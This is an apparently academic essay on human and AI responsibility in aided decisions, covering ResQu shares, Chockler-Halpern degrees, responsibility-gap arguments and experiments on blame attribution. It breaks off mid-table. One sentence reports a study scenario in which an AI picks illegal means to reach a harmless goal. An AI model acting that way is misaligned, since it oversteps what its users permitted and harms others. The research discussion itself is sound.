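Five people at the factory then judged a story in which an operator obeyed a false alert during a busy shift and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator thought the operator in the story had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held the operator in the story fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar scores. Douer and colleagues acknowledge that five answers are anecdotal, but see a risk that managers will blame operators who were right to trust the system.

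The managers have a better case than the zero suggests. In the story, the shift supervisor had filled that tank half an hour earlier, and a full tank lasts about four hours. The operator could have learned this by calling the supervisor, and would then have had strong grounds to doubt the alert. The zero describes the best general policy for an operator with an ordinary memory of the tanks, but it doesn't show whether this operator should have called before acting on this alert.

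### Measures for a single past decision

In 2011 the bank UBS lost more than $2 billion to unauthorised trading after failing to act on a warning from its risk systems. Its chief executive resigned. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) ask whether people should have to resign whenever they disregard a warning that proves correct. If the same person has used a system many times, an investigator can calculate their average share of responsibility by applying the original formula to the records. A single event provides no distribution, so Douer and Meyer propose two other measures for that case.

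One measure is the person's share of the information behind the decision. It compares three estimates of the probability that the warning is correct: one from the machine's output alone, one from the person's evidence alone, and one that combines the two by Bayes' rule.

information share = D(combined, machine) ÷ (D(combined, machine) + D(combined, person))

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the combined estimate is the same as the machine's, the person's evidence added nothing and the share is 0.

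The other measure is how reasonable the chosen action was, given everything the person knew at the time:

reasonableness = e^(expected value of the action taken) ÷ e^(expected value of the best action)

The numerical example is abstract, but it fits a bank clerk who reviews fraud alerts. One transaction in five is fraudulent, and the system has flagged this one. The flag alone would put the chance of fraud at 72%, and the clerk's own evidence alone would put it at 1%. Combined, they put it at 8%, which is much closer to the clerk's estimate, and the clerk's information share is 79%. A correct decision earns 10 points, a false accusation loses 10, and a missed fraud loses 20. Letting the transaction through has an expected value of 7.6, against −8.4 for blocking it. The clerk lets it through, and it turns out to be fraudulent. The decision still scores 100% for reasonableness, even though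 the clerk supplied most of the information and the bank lost money.

This distinguishes a bad decision from a bad outcome, which an inquiry after a loss can easily fail to do. However, although the reasonableness formula always gives the best action 100%, its score for any other action depends on an arbitrary choice of units. In the example, blocking the transaction scores practically zero, but it scores about 20% if the investigator divides all the payoffs by ten, which changes nothing about the choice. The information share is difficult to estimate because someone has to reconstruct the strength of the clerk's evidence when everyone already knows how the case ended.

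### Counting the changes needed to make a person decisive

Computer scientists had a measure of responsibility for single events well before ResQu. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, defines a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on what that person did. Someone who did not help cause the outcome has a degree of responsibility of 0.

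Suppose a candidate wins a vote 11–0. No single voter could have changed the result. If five of the others had voted the other way, the count would have been 6–5 and each remaining supporter would have been decisive. N is therefore 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, N is 0 and each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1.

The six degrees in the close vote add up to 6, so they are not shares of a whole. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that the degree does not behave like a probability, even though it lies between 0 and 1. Still, according to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the measure qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility.

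The two approaches can give opposite answers for the physician. If she signs every prescription unread, her degree of responsibility is still 1 for each, because the patient gets the drug only if she signs, but her ResQu share is close to zero. The degree reflects that she could have stopped each prescription, and the share reflects that the software determined what she signed over the year. If the clinic instead required approval from any two of the physician, the pharmacist and the software, and all three approved, her approval would become decisive only if one of the others withheld approval. Her degree of responsibility would then be 1/2.

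Douer and Meyer decided against this measure because it requires a known set of actions and a known outcome. A designer choosing between two systems has neither and wants an average over future cases.

Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what she believed before acting. In one example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman who had it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. In another example, a doctor gives a patient with high blood pressure a drug that is dangerous for people with that condition, and the patient dies. If the doctor had no idea of the danger, the degree of blame is 0, but it is high if the calculation uses what the doctor should have known from the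 medical literature. The formula works with either set of beliefs, so whoever applies it has to argue for one of them. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out the person's intentions and alternatives, though they accept that moral judgement needs both.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that measures based on contribution tend to blame whoever contributed most. They start from a comparison with a system in which humans decide everything:

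blameworthiness = the larger of 0 and P(error with the AI system) − P(error with humans only)

Qi and colleagues then discount the result if the AI system saves money. For particular errors, they ask whether a human would have made the same mistake and whether the AI had referred the case to a human. They tried this on chest X-rays with a system that decided the cases it was confident about and referred the rest. Of 158 errors, the human was responsible for 2. In another 83, the human would also have been wrong, but the AI never referred the case. In the remaining 73, the human would have been right. Qi and colleagues hold the AI and the designers of its referral rule responsible for both of these groups.

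The "human" in this test was a stronger neural network, so the numbers illustrate the method and do not describe doctors. The method's advantage is that it assigns no blame to a person for cases she never saw. Its weakness is that it compares the machine with unaided humans. If the machine is more accurate, as it was on the hard diagnostic cases in Microsoft's benchmark, the formula gives a blameworthiness of 0 for introducing it, however carelessly the hospital did so.

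### What the share actually measures

Three simple cases show where ResQu goes wrong. If the physician ignores both the software and the patient and tosses a coin, her choices have no connection with the machine's output, so her share is 100%. If she does the opposite of every recommendation out of spite, anyone who knows the recommendation can predict her choice, so her share is 0. If she prescribes the drug to every patient, her choices have no entropy, so the formula divides zero by zero.

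The calculation is most troubling for a good doctor who never looks at the software's output. Suppose that she and the software are each right 99% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that half of the patients need the drug. The two still agree in about 98% of cases, because both are usually right, and her share comes out at about 14%. Similarly, in the sorting task, a skilled student who ignored the strong aid would have had a share of about 77%, although the aid influenced none of the student's choices.

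The formula measures how unpredictable a person's choices are to someone who knows the machine's output. This equals the person's causal contribution only if the machine's influence is the only reason the two agree, but usually they also agree because both respond to the facts of the case. A ResQu score calculated only from routine records therefore cannot distinguish a doctor who copies the machine from one who independently reaches the same decisions. To find out whether the advice influenced a decision, a researcher would have to change the advice and see whether the decision changed too. Experiments with planted errors do this, and a clinic could do it by withholding the recommendation for a random sample of patients. Having the doctor record a decision before seeing the recommendation would also help.

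A similar dispute concerns written work. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) divides the information a text shares with the human's input by the text's total information. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which discusses AI-assisted research in information theory, recommends describing who did what instead of giving such percentages, because a split between human and machine has no stable meaning unless someone specifies what is being split, such as time spent or amount of text. Contributions can also depend on one another. For example, a human may reformulate a problem so that an AI can prove a lemma, which the human then uses to finish the proof.

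If the physician's questions brought out the history of bleeding that the software then used, the software's output partly reflects her work, but ResQu counts that work as the machine's. In ResQu, a share of 8% means that 8% of the uncertainty about her choices remains once the recommendation is known, which is different from her being 8% to blame.

### From a causal share to blame

Blame depends not only on a person's share but also on what she knew, what she could have done and what her role required, none of which appears in the formula. The physician who signs without opening the record has a share near zero because she neglected her duty, and it would be odd if that neglect also reduced her blame. The clerk's case shows that a high share is not enough to establish blame.

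The share is more useful when a hospital compares the share the model predicts for a competent person with the share the hospital measures. If the predicted share is 50% and the measured share is 5%, the physician contributed much less than she could have, which is a reason to ask why. She may have been careless, or the clinic may have given her only twenty seconds per patient. If the predicted share is 5% and the measured share is 50%, she is probably overruling an aid that is more accurate than she is, as the students with the strong aid did.

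If both are close to zero, she is using the aid as well as anyone could, and there was little for her to add. Douer and Meyer are most concerned about this case. They argue that requiring a human in the loop does not guarantee meaningful human control, and that it can expose the person to liability and self-reproach for outcomes she barely influenced. A hospital can use their calculation to identify this problem before it buys the software. It could then give her information the software lacks, for example by having her talk with the patient, or stop counting her signature as a safeguard.

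Even here, the prediction depends on treating the physician's skill and the software's accuracy as fixed and known. It also averages over all patients, so the physician may add little on average and still be the only person who could have noticed that this patient's record was missing his second bleed.

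## Whether responsibility can go missing

Suppose the man takes the anticoagulant and dies of a bleed because the software missed the second bleed in his record and the physician signed. Her share of such decisions is close to zero, the software's makers never saw his record, and the software cannot bear moral responsibility. His family may find that everyone they turn to has an excuse. Philosophers disagree about whether all of these excuses can be valid at the same time.

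### The argument from learning machines

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) began the debate. Matthias argues that with ordinary machines, responsibility follows control. The operating manual describes what the machine will do, and anyone who uses it as described accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible.

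A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower adjust themselves to the flow of passengers. One day a lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the executive misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. The delay isn't a defect in the usual sense either, because a lift that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. The manufacturer might be able to show that 97% of its lifts run within 1% of their best performance, but Matthias doesn't think this statistic determines who is responsible for this particular wait.

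The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. Some machines that learn do harmful things that nobody, including their makers and operators, could foresee or control.
3. The machines are not responsible either.
4. So for some harms, nobody is responsible.

Matthias leaves the premise about machines implicit. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024) states and challenges it, but most replies concern the other two premises.

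A case where nobody is responsible is not always troubling. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is to blame and society bears the cost. He worries that learning machines will make such cases common, even where a victim seems entitled to hold someone to account. He considers it unrealistic to give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

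### What a human's approval changes

Unlike the lift, the clinic's software cannot act without someone's approval. The physician could have refused to sign, so the claim that nobody had control is false in her case. The claim that nobody could foresee the harm may still be true. She could not have predicted that the software would overlook a bleed in this record, and perhaps nothing on the screen showed that it had. She is responsible for signing, but her responsibility for giving a dangerous drug to a man who had bled twice depends on what she could have known.

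Matthias rejected human approval as a remedy. His example was a system for rural areas without a senior pathologist, which would look for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. An expert could check every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but then nobody would need the machine. That objection does not apply to a clinic that buys software for doctors it already employs. Matthias also argued that people cannot supervise a machine that is too fast for them or has better information than they do. This argument fits the physician's situation better.

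*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI system, which has a better record than he does, reports with high confidence that the tumour is benign. He has disagreed with the system several times before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant and the patient dies. The radiologist had control over the decision and his suspicion was correct, but it is hard to blame him for following what looked like the better evidence.

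Babushkina, in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, is less forgiving of people in this position. Users of a decision aid are not coerced and can still look for relevant information, so they have an obligation to evaluate the reasons for believing its output, and they may be to blame if they let their own understanding of the matter weaken. In Babushkina's example, someone must decide whether to adopt an animal they cannot see, using only a classifier's estimate of how likely it is to be a dog. The classifier has a high success rate, but it identifies wolves by the snow in the background, because every wolf in its training images stood in snow.

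The example supports Babushkina's point that a good overall record is not enough, since the person also needs to know whether it covers cases like hers. But she could not discover the problem with the snow from the output alone. The hospital that bought the physician's software was in a much better position than she was to demand a test for that kind of problem.

In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) considers the usual concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two concepts, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. AI-assisted decisions are a good reason to separate knowledge from control, because a clinic can give a physician a veto without giving her any way to know when to use it.

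### Values that may belong to nobody

In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) argues that the search for someone to blame overlooks the problem that a person's AI-assisted decision may not be their own, even if the AI's recommendation contains no error and harms nobody.

Zeiser's example is Susan, a recruiter with one job to offer. She wants a balance of men and women, sometimes puts team spirit or specialist skills first, and likes a good work ethic but is wary of workaholics. When she reads every application herself, her choice expresses these values. To save time, she starts using a system that ranks the candidates. She understands roughly how it works, but not how it weighs experience against education or how it assesses a candidate's commitment to diversity. If she follows the ranking, its weighting largely determines who gets the job.

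An attributability gap arises when a decision aid presupposes values that significantly influence the decision and the person using it has not endorsed them as her own. The gap remains even if the system happens to weigh everything as she would, because she still has not exercised the judgement that the decision reflects.

Sometimes the values belong to someone else, such as the designer or the employer, but in other cases it is hard to say whose they are. Zeiser describes software that learns from past treatment decisions for breast cancer, predicts what clinicians would do for a new patient, and presents the probability of each treatment as a recommendation score. Suppose the anticoagulant software worked this way and had learned from ten doctors, six who always prescribed the drug to patients like the man and four who never did. It would give the drug a score of 60%, which looks like a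 mild preference, though none of the ten doctors had one. Neither the physician nor the programmers chose this weighting of strokes against bleeds, since the programmers only set the software to imitate past practice.

One remedy is to show the physician the values behind the recommendation so that she can endorse or reject them. Zeiser warns that current explanation methods only partly do this, because they may show which facts influenced the output but not why those facts should count in favour of a treatment. A more ambitious remedy is to let the physician set the values, for example by entering how many serious bleeds she would accept to prevent one stroke. Zeiser prefers this to software that infers a user's preferences from her data, because the physician would know which values she had chosen. Zeiser is concerned with the agency of the person deciding, which is generally distinct from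 the autonomy of the person affected. In medicine the two may be closely linked, because ideally a physician respects her patient's values and helps him reach an informed decision.

People borrow values without machines too. A physician who follows a clinical guideline adopts a committee's view of how to weigh the risk of stroke against the risk of bleeding. Zeiser accepts that some borrowing is unavoidable and concludes that attributability comes in degrees. A guideline seems to leave a smaller gap than the imitating software does, because the committee can publish and defend its reasons. How much the gap matters also depends on the decision. Many people would mind if a decision to stop treating a dying relative expressed nothing of the doctor's character, but few would mind this about a routine refill.

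Finding someone to blame does not close this kind of gap. Susan may deserve blame for relying on a system she did not understand, and her company may agree to compensate anyone it rejects unfairly, but the choice of candidate would still not reflect her judgement.

### When the aid only describes

Descriptive aids report facts and leave people to decide what to do. If software classifies a mole as potentially cancerous, for example, the doctor and patient can still remove it, watch it or leave it alone. Zeiser accepts that such aids avoid the most obvious problems, but argues that a subtler gap in responsibility remains because people have to make value judgements to produce the facts.

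Philosophers of science have long argued that how much evidence someone should require for a claim depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong. The cautious aid in Douer and Meyer's second experiment illustrates this. Its red signal meant "defective", but its threshold was set as if missing a defect were much worse than raising a false alarm. A student who took the signal as a plain fact would have adopted that priority without noticing.

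Software that reports only a probability has no such threshold, but its developers still had to decide what counts as a bleed, whose records to use, and whether it should be equally accurate for different groups of patients. Zeiser cites a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of commercial systems that classify people's gender from photographs. The systems performed worst on women with darker skin, largely because the training data were unrepresentative. Developers can produce such a dataset through carelessness, without deliberately judging whose faces matter, but anyone who corrects it has to decide what a fair sample of humanity would be.

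Zeiser adds that how a person establishes facts is part of her character. If a clinician is thorough about evidence but her software's developers were not, her decision is less thorough than she realises. This worry is weaker than the one about recommendations, because the physician still weighs strokes against bleeds herself, and doctors already rely on research they did not conduct. Zeiser replies that machine learning developers often rely on intuition where scientists would follow a documented method. If so, better documentation would reduce the gap without removing the software.

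### Sceptics about gaps

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) challenges those who believe in such gaps to say when they occur. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle that she can neither control nor predict, without trying to reduce the risks. The vehicle injures bystanders. Its unpredictability does not excuse her, because she should have done more to limit the danger. A gap can therefore arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. Those who believe in gaps have to describe conduct that would be blameworthy with a conventional machine but is blameless because the machine is autonomous. Königs does not rule out such cases, but thinks nobody has specified them. He also doubts that gaps would encourage carelessness, since careless people could still be blamed.

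Lang and colleagues' example of the radiologist does not obviously meet this challenge. He would have been just as blameless if he had deferred to a conventional test with an equally good record, so the AI's autonomy does not explain why he is excused. Someone who believes in responsibility gaps might instead compare the AI with a human colleague. If the radiologist had deferred to a more expert doctor who then misread the scan, there would have been a second person to hold responsible. Johannes Himmelreich defines gaps by this kind of comparison. Königs objects that the result depends on details the comparison leaves open, since a colleague who read the scan carefully and made an understandable mistake might be blameless too.

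Königs also holds that gaps, if they exist, are not much of a problem. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a gap nobody cares about makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Much of this dispute is about what "gap" means. Königs counts any absence of responsibility due to a machine's autonomy as a gap, and he says he would deny that gaps exist if the definition also required that someone ought to be responsible.

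Tigard (2021) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that responsibility does not go missing. As Danaher (2022) presents the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, either people can trace responsibility for what the machine did to a human, so there is no gap, or they cannot, so it is illegitimate to demand that someone be held responsible. The second half seems too quick, because the family may have no grounds to blame the physician but can still object that the hospital put her in a position where she could not catch the error. That complaint is against the hospital, though, which supports Tigard's broader view that there is no gap. If the hospital had also taken every reasonable precaution, the death would look much more like an accident.

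Tigard suggests that people can repair any mismatch by taking measures against designers, programmers or users, or by improving how they deal with the technology in future. *Mele's Digital Zygote* (2025) asks how measures against designers would track the harm a neural network causes when its workings are opaque. It also objects that debugging the network afterwards does not stop developers from releasing unsafe products.

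Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, agree with Tigard, against Matthias, that lacking full knowledge and control of what one does is not enough to remove responsibility. People routinely lack both, so hardly anyone would otherwise be responsible for anything. But they think Tigard does not explain why holding people responsible under these conditions is justified. They justify it on the grounds that the practice trains people to become more responsible. This is partly an empirical claim, and the evidence on decision aids is not encouraging so far. In the experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, emphasising people's responsibility had no significant effect on how much they checked the AI's recommendations, though a single reminder is a weak test of a lifelong practice.

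Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the disagreement about gaps to an older one about what makes someone responsible. On one view, a person's control and knowledge determine whether she is responsible, and people who react to her can be right or wrong about it. On the other, which goes back to P. F. Strawson, practices such as resentment and gratitude constitute responsibility. Oimann and Tollon found no author who combined Strawson's view with a belief in gaps. On his view, a public that resents the hospital after an AI error may be helping to make the hospital responsible. This risks making responsibility a matter of popular opinion, so defenders of the view usually add that the reaction must be fitting.

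### Answerability without fault

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, because people can be answerable for harm without being at fault. On his account, a person is answerable if they caused the harm and had a duty to guard against it. In his main example, which comes from Bernard Williams, a lorry driver who has taken every precaution runs over a child. Shoemaker holds that the driver is not answerable, because the accident does not reflect any judgement that he endorses or ought to revise. Kiener thinks that the child's parents can demand an answer from the driver, even if all he can say is that he did his best and could not prevent it.

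To support this, Kiener borrows an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. When someone fails to do what she had reason to do, the same reason is now a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who cannot take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Similarly, because the driver had a duty to guard against accidents, he still has something to do after one. He would disrespect the family if he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, and he avoids this partly by answering their questions. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, not as a proof. An opponent could accept that decency requires the driver to speak to the parents and still deny that he is responsible for the death.

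This strict answerability resembles strict liability in law, under which a person can owe compensation without being at fault. However, evidence of care does not affect strict liability, whereas a person who is strictly answerable can use it to show that she does not deserve blame.

On Kiener's account, the family has a claim on the physician, who caused the prescription and had a duty to guard against bleeding. They may also have a claim on the engineers, testers, regulators and screen designers. But Matthias and Königs are mainly concerned with blame, and many people can be answerable for a harm when nobody is to blame for it. Kiener's account identifies many people who owe the family an explanation and an acknowledgement, but possibly nobody they can justly resent.

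Lang and colleagues, who believe that responsibility gaps exist, propose that clinicians, hospitals, programmers and their companies should voluntarily share some responsibility for harms they are not strictly to blame for. In an earlier paper, *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* (2022), Kiener asked whether people could take responsibility in this way just by saying that they do. A declaration can plausibly create a duty to explain or compensate, but it doesn't change whether the speaker knew about the missed bleed.

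### Gaps worth having

Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are welcome because some choices are tragic, meaning that moral obligations conflict and no decision can satisfy them all. For example, a physician may be able to save only one of two patients, one aged 80 and the other 50. Taking responsibility for such a choice is distressing and invites blame for an unavoidable loss. Delegating the choice to another person moves the distress to them, as social media companies do when they employ moderators to look at traumatic material. A machine does not suffer, so delegating to it causes less distress, but only if people do not then trace the responsibility back to a human. Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and reliable machines, and warns that people who delegate too much may lose their capacity for moral judgement.

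Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegation does not reduce responsibility. If a hospital's managers let a machine divide their budget between treatments, they are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher answers that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when any way of dividing the money would leave a moral stain, and that people should not blame anyone for tragic choices anyway. The second answer weakens the case for the machine, because if nobody deserves blame for a tragic choice, the machine's advantage is that it spares people distress and blame they never deserved.

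The argument also focuses on the decision-maker's burden. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) criticises research on human oversight for similarly focusing on the professional and neglecting the person affected. The family of a patient who was refused a ventilator may want a human to explain the decision, whether or not anyone deserves blame.

Danaher's argument offers little relief to a human in the loop, who still has to sign and so keeps the burden of the choice. She may also take the blame for a system she had no part in designing. Danaher cites Madeleine Elish's term for this, the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The missed bleed was also an error about the facts, not a tragic choice, and a better system would have avoided it.

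### Tracking and tracing

Another approach is to design systems so that responsibility gaps don't arise. The idea of meaningful human control came out of the debate over autonomous weapons, where critics pointed out that a person who merely presses a button may control very little. Kozlovski (2025) explains in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed the idea into a philosophical framework in 2018. They adapted Fischer and Ravizza's account, on which a person has control if the process behind her act responds to reasons and is her own. The framework sets two conditions for the whole system, including the people and rules around the software.

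*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons. It has to identify them, weigh them and act on the result. A self-driving car should take account of its passenger's wish to be home in time for the football, but not by taking sharp turns at high speed. In the clinic, tracking fails if a second bleed in the record changes neither the recommendation nor the prescription. It can still succeed when the software misses the bleed if the physician reliably notices such things, because she is part of the system.

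*Tracing* requires at least one person who can understand what the system is capable of and appreciates her own moral responsibility for what it does. The framework deliberately leaves open how much she must understand. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Naming the safety driver as the responsible person would not have been enough for tracing, because the driver would also have needed suitable training and a realistic opportunity to act. A physician with twenty seconds for each recommendation lacks that opportunity.

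A system can meet one condition without the other. Software that responds to all the right reasons but that nobody understands would satisfy only tracking. A physician who understands the software, accepts responsibility for its use, and has the training, time and authority to overrule it satisfies tracing. Tracking still fails if neither she nor the software takes account of what the patient wants. The framework is a standard for designers, though researchers have also begun to test whether the public assigns blame according to it.

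Tracing closes Matthias's gap only if a general understanding of the system is enough for responsibility. The physician may know that the software sometimes overlooks bleeds but be unable to foresee that it will overlook this one. General knowledge often seems to be enough, as in Königs's example of the engineer, because someone who knows of a risk can take precautions against it. If that person takes them and the harm still occurs, the framework ensures that someone can be asked about it, but not that anyone is to blame.

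The two conditions also do not close Zeiser's gap, because the framework does not specify whose reasons the system must track. Software could respond to widely accepted moral reasons and leave no room for the physician's own values.

### When reasons do not settle the choice

Kozlovski objects that the relevant reasons do not always favour a single option, which he calls reasons underdetermination. The man's prescription could be an example, because there may be no common scale for weighing the risk of a stroke against the risk of a bleed. This differs from a tie, because if prescribing and waiting were exactly equal, any small advantage, such as a slightly cheaper drug, would settle the choice. Often such an advantage would not settle it, and both options would remain reasonable.

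Kozlovski argues that this is a problem for both conditions, and the clinic example shows how it could be. Tracking requires the system to act on the overall balance of reasons, but here the reasons favour neither option overall. One program might recommend the drug and another might recommend waiting, although both respond to every relevant reason. Something else, such as a default setting, must then have produced the difference. Tracing is a problem because the physician can understand the system perfectly and still be unable to say why the man got the drug rather than the alternative. She can show that the prescription was reasonable, but waiting was reasonable too, and if she simply followed the recommendation, she hardly made the choice between them herself.

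A defender of the framework could reply that the tracking requirement should be weaker. The system would have to exclude every option that the reasons exclude and indicate when more than one remains. The physician and the man would then choose, and their choice would express their own values because the reasons had not settled it. This would also reduce Zeiser's gap. However, the software would have to recognise when the reasons do not settle the choice, which is harder than producing a score, and the process takes time that a busy clinic may not have.

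Danaher might prefer to let the machine choose, since these cases resemble the tragic choices he describes. Letting it choose is most attractive when several people need something that only one can have, and any human who decides between them must fail someone. But the man is choosing between risks to himself. If he is well enough to discuss them, he has a better claim to choose than the physician or the software.

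## Whom people blame when an aided decision goes wrong

The man's family may blame the physician, the software, its makers or the clinic, whatever philosophers conclude about responsibility gaps. In several experiments, people put much of the blame on the human, even though many people distrust AI.

### The lending experiments

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four online experiments with 1,801 participants. In each story, a bank finds that a two-member lending team has made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but it is unclear which member was at fault. The team pairs an employee with either an AI system or a second employee. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 (all on the teammate) to 100 (all on the first employee). In some versions, participants imagined that they were the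 first employee. The effect size, d, is the difference between the two averages, measured in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Participants | First employee | Score with AI teammate | Score with human teammate | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 in both versions | Someone else | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2, minor harm | | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
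| 3 | 296 | Oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 601 in both versions | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| 4 | | Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

On average, the first employee's score was about 10 points higher with an AI teammate. People who imagined working with a human colleague always gave themselves less than half the responsibility, as one would expect if they were protecting themselves. With an AI teammate, they accepted more than half in two of three experiments.

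The slider makes these results harder to interpret. Participants could not assign responsibility to the bank or the software's makers, so any points they took off the AI went to the employee. Someone who thought that software cannot be responsible for anything had to blame the employee, however innocent the employee seemed. Answers also varied more when the teammate was an AI. In the serious version of the second experiment, the standard deviation was 23 points with an AI and 11 with a human. Many people may have split responsibility evenly between two humans but disagreed about how much to give software. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the experiments, though the effect appeared in all four.

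### Why the human teammate gets more blame

Nyilasy and colleagues think people see an AI system as a constrained implementer that works within instructions and limits set by others, so they assume that the human was the one who could have questioned or overruled the result. In the second experiment, participants also compared the two teammates' autonomy on a slider. The employee scored about 71 out of 100 when paired with an AI and 53 when paired with a colleague. In a statistical model, this difference accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points of extra responsibility. But participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so some of them may have rated the employee as more autonomous to justify their earlier answer.

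The team tested two rival explanations. The first was that working with AI threatens people's sense of their own worth, and that they compensate by owning up to mistakes. But in the third experiment, an AI teammate did not make people feel significantly more threatened, and those who did feel threatened accepted less responsibility. The second was that people see less of a mind in an AI. People did rate the AI as having less of a mind, but in the fourth experiment these ratings did not predict how they divided responsibility.

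*It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports that people blame an AI more when they see a mind in it. In one of its experiments, some participants read about an AI named Tony, who likes to play the guitar and can make intentional decisions. This description makes Tony sound less constrained as well as more like it has a mind, so autonomy could also explain the result.

If autonomy matters, the type of machine and its role should matter too. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes a case in which a human sets an innocuous goal and an AI chooses illegal means to reach it. Participants blamed the AI more than the human. An adviser, by contrast, has no say in the final decision. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged people who had followed advice to act selfishly. The adviser's average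 responsibility score was 37.8 for a human and 35.7 for an AI. This difference of about two points may be so small because neither adviser could impose a decision. The physician's software is closer to an adviser than to a teammate, so the 10 points from the lending experiments may be too high for her case.

### What the person was in a position to do

*In the loop, out of sync* describes two experiments from 2026, with 780 participants, that varied how much control the human had. In the story, a hospital's AI system wrongly gives a patient low priority and the patient dies. Participants rated the system, a nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it. In the first experiment (260 people), they held the nurse about equally responsible whether she had to authorise each decision (in the loop) or only supervised the system and could step in (on the loop),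 a distinction that lawyers and regulators emphasise. They held her far less responsible when she had no part in the decision (d above 1.39).

The second experiment (520 people) also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. When the system did not meet them, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible but did not hold the nurse any less responsible. The lending experiments could not have produced this result, because their slider divided a fixed amount of responsibility.

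Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, found a more gradual change. In their study, 300 adults each read about a legal recommendation that gave too little weight to mitigating evidence, and rated the human reviewer and the AI on a seven-point scale.

| What the AI did | Human's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Found and organised documents | 5.56 | 1.99 |
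| Drafted a recommendation that the reviewer could change | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis, while the reviewer mainly checked for procedural errors | 3.87 | 4.76 |

The three stories varied the AI's work, the reviewer's authority and the opportunities to intervene all at once, so Liu and Li cannot tell which of these lowered the human's rating.

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two earlier experiments on bail decisions, based on real cases from Florida in which a program called COMPAS had scored defendants' risk of reoffending. In each experiment, about 200 people read eight cases and rated an AI or a human on eight kinds of responsibility. The AI or human advised the judge in one experiment and made the decision in the other. On average, participants gave AIs and humans similar ratings for blame, for causing the outcome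 and for owing compensation. They gave humans higher ratings for having the task, the authority, the skills and the duty to oversee the process.

Participants blamed AIs and humans equally but not heavily, rating blame and liability lowest of the eight. They agreed most strongly that the adviser or decision-maker should justify its advice or decision, and they expected this of AIs almost as much as of humans. These results do not contradict the lending experiments, because participants rated one party at a time and never had to divide responsibility between a human and an AI. In the experiment on advisers, they did not rate the judge who followed the advice.

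### Doctors who overrule the machine

According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) and AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* report the percentages of jurors who sided with the patient.

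| What jurors learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
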